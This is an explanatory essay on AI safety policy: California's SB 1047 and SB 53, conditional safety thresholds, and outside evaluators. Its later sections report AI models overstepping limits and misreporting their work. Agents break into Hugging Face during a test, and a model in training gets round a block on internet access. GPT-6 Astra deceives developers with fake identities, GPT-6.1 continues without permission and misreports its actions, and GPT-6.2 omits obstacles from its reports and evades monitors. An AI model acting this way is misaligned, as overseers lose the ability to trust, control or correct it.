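They give several reasons why the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can work well until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. Many academic computer scientists have also received money from the companies that new laws would affect.

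Casper and colleagues also compare recent arguments about AI with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, such as a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one does. By 1965 the Surgeon General was already publicising the dangers of smoking, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

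More usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these usually cost less and produce information.

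"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one. The paper argues that most of the documentation should be compulsory because lawyers often advise companies not to write down hazards, since the records could later be used against them in court. Under a voluntary system, an honest company would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoided.

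Casper and colleagues also criticised Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford. In 2024 he and 16 colleagues had written that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper's group objected that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. In 2025 Bommasani and a slightly different group argued more fully in *Science* that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

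The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They disagree about how much proof a restrictive rule needs and how suspicious to be of people who ask for more proof.

An invented example shows why a process rule can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Suppose a ban on some type of AI system would lose benefits worth 100 and prevent a loss of 1,000 if the system is dangerous. A reporting rule costs 2 and, if the system is dangerous, has a 50% chance of revealing it in time for a ban. One legislator puts the chance of danger at 2% and another at 30%. The table gives the expected value of each choice compared with having no rule.

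| | Reporting rule | Ban now |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical legislator (2%) | 7 | −80 |
| Worried legislator (30%) | 133 | 200 |

For the sceptic, the reporting rule is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) − 2 = 7. Both legislators prefer it to nothing, although the worried one would rather have the ban. But the case for collecting evidence depends on somebody being able and willing to act on it. If the reports led to a timely ban only one time in ten, the rule would be worth −0.2 to the sceptic, who would then oppose it.

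### The case against regulating early

Opponents of early regulation dispute that the danger is known. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The forecasting tournament gives them some support, since accuracy on short-term questions revealed almost nothing about whose long-term forecasts to trust. On this view, a legislator who acts on a 10% risk of catastrophe is relying on a number that nobody can check.

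The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with computers. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison and a search engine gives the same instructions, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. A special law for chatbots would then impose costs without making anyone much safer.

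Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded an AI company, feared that California's bill would make developers responsible for what strangers did with their models, and that developers might then stop sharing models with universities and small firms. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses and leave the general technology alone.

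This argument is strong when harm appears gradually and courts can deal with it under existing law, but weaker when the first serious failure might be enormous. It also gives governments a reason to require disclosure, because nobody can estimate marginal risk without information that the companies hold.

### Precaution when the threat itself is disputed

Some lawyers think international law already requires governments to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) distinguishes three situations: scientists agree that a risk exists, they accept that it is possible but don't know how likely it is, or they disagree about whether there is a threat at all. The paper places human extinction caused by AI in the last group and argues that the precautionary principle still applies.

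They base this partly on the Rio wording of the principle. An international court for the law of the sea has also held that governments must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. In the climate negotiations of the 1990s, a diplomat for small island states said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to argue against waiting for proof.

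The legal status of precaution is still unsettled. The WTO panel that ruled on genetically modified crops in 2006 noted that lawyers still disagreed over whether precaution was a general principle of international law. Some scholars would apply it only to the environment, and others think it allows governments to act but doesn't require them to. Druzin and colleagues would go further and require developers to prove their products safe, but they admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

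Their argument is more convincing as a defence of a government that chooses to regulate than as proof that every government must. It also leaves open what the rules should be, since a government could respond to the same uncertain threat by requiring reports or by halting development.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some expensive modifications. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

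An official analysis described the bill's purpose as reducing risks from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters could see this as foresight. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would make developers write about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality".

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Li, Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. All six were leading AI researchers, and Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so a legislator could not have settled the matter by comparing credentials. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, but that didn't show that his arguments were wrong.

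Wiener had already weakened the bill to win over some critics. He dropped a proposed state agency and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wrote that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The veto left existing law in place, so developers could go on releasing their models.

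### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Li led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers. It recommended more transparency, outside checks, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

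The working group accepted modelling, simulations and historical experience as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The group was uncertain whether the people who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but thought that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they were. This is close to Casper and colleagues' position, even though one of SB 1047's best-known opponents led the group.

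Wiener used these recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Most of its duties took effect in January 2026. The table compares the two measures.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, and some modified versions | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
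| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish it, with some deletions allowed |
| Release | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model and its risk assessments; no ban on release |
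| Use inside the company | Same limits, except for training and testing | Send the state regular summaries of the risks |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
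| Large computing providers | Check the identity of customers who could train a covered model | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly staff who deal with safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations, if harm occurred or was imminent | $1 million per violation |

If the computing for a model cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

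SB 53 is mostly a process law. A developer has to follow its own published safety plan and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but it can still release a model that outsiders consider too dangerous. The law makes evidence of a problem easier to gather but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. To do so, the state may need a new law or a lawsuit under an existing one.

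### Adding outside checks

SB 53 relies heavily on companies to describe themselves accurately. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law on AI audits, and in September California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405. Both California measures began in 2025 as proposals for outside scrutiny. The original SB 813 would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The original AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

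Independent checks address one of the UN panel's complaints, that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. But these checks need auditors who understand the systems and don't depend on the developers for most of their income. Protecting certified companies from lawsuits, as SB 813 first proposed, could also give them less reason to be careful if the certifier's standards were low.

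Some opponents of process rules had warned that information gathered under one law would become the basis for stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That might not reassure developers, but anyone who wants evidence-based policy has little reason to object to stricter laws adopted for that reason.

### Did people agree for different reasons?

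SB 53 may have succeeded because people could support it without agreeing about AI's dangers. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same practical measure for different reasons without resolving their deeper disagreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since countries with different philosophies accepted the same list of rights.

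In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to the split between AI researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more capable future systems. They thought both groups could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, for example, because it harms people now and could leave society less able to handle later dangers. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

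Experts' disagreement about catastrophe clearly meets the first condition, since the forecasters' discussions in 2023 left most of it unresolved. Urgency is harder to establish, because people who think catastrophe is remote may see no need to hurry. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes an urgency that others could dispute.

SB 53 offered something to groups with different priorities. It gave people who feared a catastrophe safety plans and incident reports, and it gave researchers who doubted the danger data that might show who was right. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which appealed to people worried about a few companies controlling AI. Anthropic, which already published a safety plan, endorsed the bill partly because it would hold competitors to similar standards.

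There is also good evidence for a rival explanation, that SB 53 became law because it required less of companies. SB 1047 also had supporters with different concerns, and it included a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers, but Newsom vetoed it after it passed the legislature. SB 53 left out SB 1047's annual audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size, yet he signed SB 53 with the same computing threshold.

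He may have had a principled reason for that. In defending crude thresholds, Casper and colleagues point out that they do more harm when they trigger a ban than when they trigger paperwork. The Chamber of Progress and another technology trade group also opposed SB 53, despite its milder duties.

The milder duties probably explain the signature better than a new willingness to set theories aside. Sunstein's idea explains why the supporters did not have to settle the probability of catastrophe first. The two explanations are compatible, because people with different reasons for supporting a rule can agree on it more easily when it requires little. A strict law that passed with equally mixed support would be a better test of Sunstein's idea, and SB 1047 came close to being one.

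Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle and can postpone a necessary debate. They also warn against agreeing only on vague principles. SB 53 avoids some of that vagueness by setting deadlines and penalties, but it lets each large developer decide what level of danger its safety plan should treat as unacceptable. Its supporters would have found that question the hardest to agree on.

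## AI developers' safety thresholds: agreeing on triggers in advance

Starting in 2023, several large AI developers published safety plans voluntarily, before California's SB 53 required them to. Most of the plans rely on conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if tests produce a stated finding. For example, a company may promise to add safeguards before it releases any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

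### Why people who disagree can make the same promise

Suppose two directors of an AI company disagree about whether its next model will be able to break into well-protected computers without human help. One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%. They agree that releasing such a model without new safeguards would do harm worth 200, and that delaying the release to build the safeguards would prevent that harm but cause a loss of 50. The table uses these invented numbers to compare two policies with releasing the model at once.

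| | Delay whatever the tests find | Delay only if the tests find the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical director (5%) | −40 | 7.5 |
| Worried director (60%) | 70 | 90 |

For the sceptical director, the promise is worth 0.05 × (200 − 50) = 7.5. Both directors prefer the promise to delaying unconditionally or not delaying at all, so they can adopt it without agreeing on whose probability is right.

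The directors do have to agree on how large the harm would be. If the sceptic put it at only 40, he would not give up 50 to prevent it, even after a positive test. The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 disagreed partly about this, and testing a model's abilities would not settle that disagreement. The directors also need to trust the test. If it missed the ability more than about 22% of the time, the worried director would prefer to delay whatever the result.

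### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company turns this idea into a procedure. It deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. For cybersecurity the steps are as follows:

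1. *Threshold.* A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.
2. *Test.* Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further.
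3. *Finding.* The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. *Safeguard.* A High model needs strong protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.
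5. *Decision.* The group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

A high score therefore doesn't trigger anything by itself. This is sensible because a test can be faulty, but it lets people with an interest in releasing the model decide whether the condition of the promise has been met.

### When a test settles nothing

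Sometimes the tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. That December the company was preparing for every new model to reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

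OpenAI took the same approach to the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

More testing settled the question within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks, but this proved little because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.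 On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Acting on "cannot rule out", as the August approach does, reverses the usual burden of proof. Testers have to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability before anyone can leave out the safeguards. This makes technical sense because a model may fail at a test attack only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. The framework therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

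If the two directors' tests are inconclusive and leave both at 40%, a rule that requires proof of the ability would let them release the model, while a rule that requires proof of its absence would make them delay. By their own figures, the delay is worth 0.4 × 200 − 50 = 30. If the tests had left them at 10%, the second rule would still make them delay, at a net loss of 30.

It is also getting harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that a later Astra model, GPT-6.2, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so a low score might only mean that it was hiding an ability. If no capable model can be shown to fall below the threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and the decision becomes which safeguards are enough.

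### A response written after the trigger

OpenAI had agreed on the Critical trigger in advance, but in 2025 it had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step. The September announcement concludes that Astra's safeguards were sufficient under the framework and mentions no new version.

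OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra either. Some training and testing continued under the stricter controls, while much other work waited until it could meet them. OpenAI could reply that it had specified adequate controls by then, which is all the framework requires. But it wrote those controls when it already had a finished model to sell, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

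Even so, the new controls were a burden on OpenAI, which estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models covered. The company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Although no threshold required it, the company had earlier paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, mainly because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test in July.

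### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also rewrite a promise before the condition that would trigger it arises. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

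In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised public roadmaps and regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use the reports to warn that the industry's overall risk is too high, even when Anthropic itself decides to proceed. If that decision depends partly on how little its own model adds to the risk, the board and a separate trust must approve the report.

Critics considered this a broken promise. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. It reports that some observers now regard all such commitments as worthless, and asks why any other developer should make one if Anthropic can't.

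Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a company that stops alone loses customers and may prevent little harm. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. The old pledge was little burden to Anthropic while its models were weak, and the company dropped it when it was closer to becoming one. Anthropic could do this without anyone else's consent, whereas no CFC maker could cancel the Montreal Protocol's cuts by itself.

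OpenAI also has an exception for competition, but it is narrower. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that last condition, none could use the exception to become the least protective. But no outsider enforces the condition, and OpenAI can change the framework at any time.

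### Different testers, different results

Developers write the thresholds and run most of the tests, and the choice of test can change how safe a model looks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible cyber tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra, which OpenAI called "our most aligned model to date", never did.

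On 28 September the British government's AI Security Institute reported almost the opposite. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the model inventing identities to deceive developers and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the institute's results may not show how it would behave in the real world, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's tests. Both sets of results could be correct, since they gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, but a customer who read only the company's announcement would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

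### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal tests can stop a release came the same day, when OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

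OpenAI seems to have made this decision by a fresh judgement rather than by applying a threshold set in advance. The framework's High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do, and OpenAI had already released one Critical model, whereas GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved. The framework lists obedience to instructions and a lack of deception among the possible safeguards, but its main text gives no pass mark for them. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), Rai reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but also that safety always involves "a trade-off". The first remark suggests a fixed standard and the second suggests weighing one thing against another, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

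This became important nearly two months later, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 partly for how it described its work to users. According to thezvi's extracts, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1 and passed the same standard, or it may have passed a lower one.

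The decision still deserves some credit. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and that OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference. He thinks OpenAI decided correctly, but that the decision should never have been left to a private company, because a competitor with more to gain might choose differently. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

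OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model in training had got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. It seems not to have followed this rule on 20 September, when the alert came after 15 minutes and the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

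OpenAI now wants to depend less on triggers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from 28 September, proposes that developers be required to document the case for safety before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, whatever the tests have found, which would place the burden of proof on them from the start. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration for now. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before its public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions, so its involvement appears optional.

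### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers got company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it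 thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators on the middle level can also publish without permission, but those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell replied that banks get whole teams with decades of practice, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Bank examiners also work for an authority that can give orders, while METR can tell the public that a company has ignored its own threshold but can't stop a release.

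By late November OpenAI did not seem to have announced a comparable team.

The first major result from Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which bears directly on thresholds for self-improving AI. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had described in October.

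METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall.
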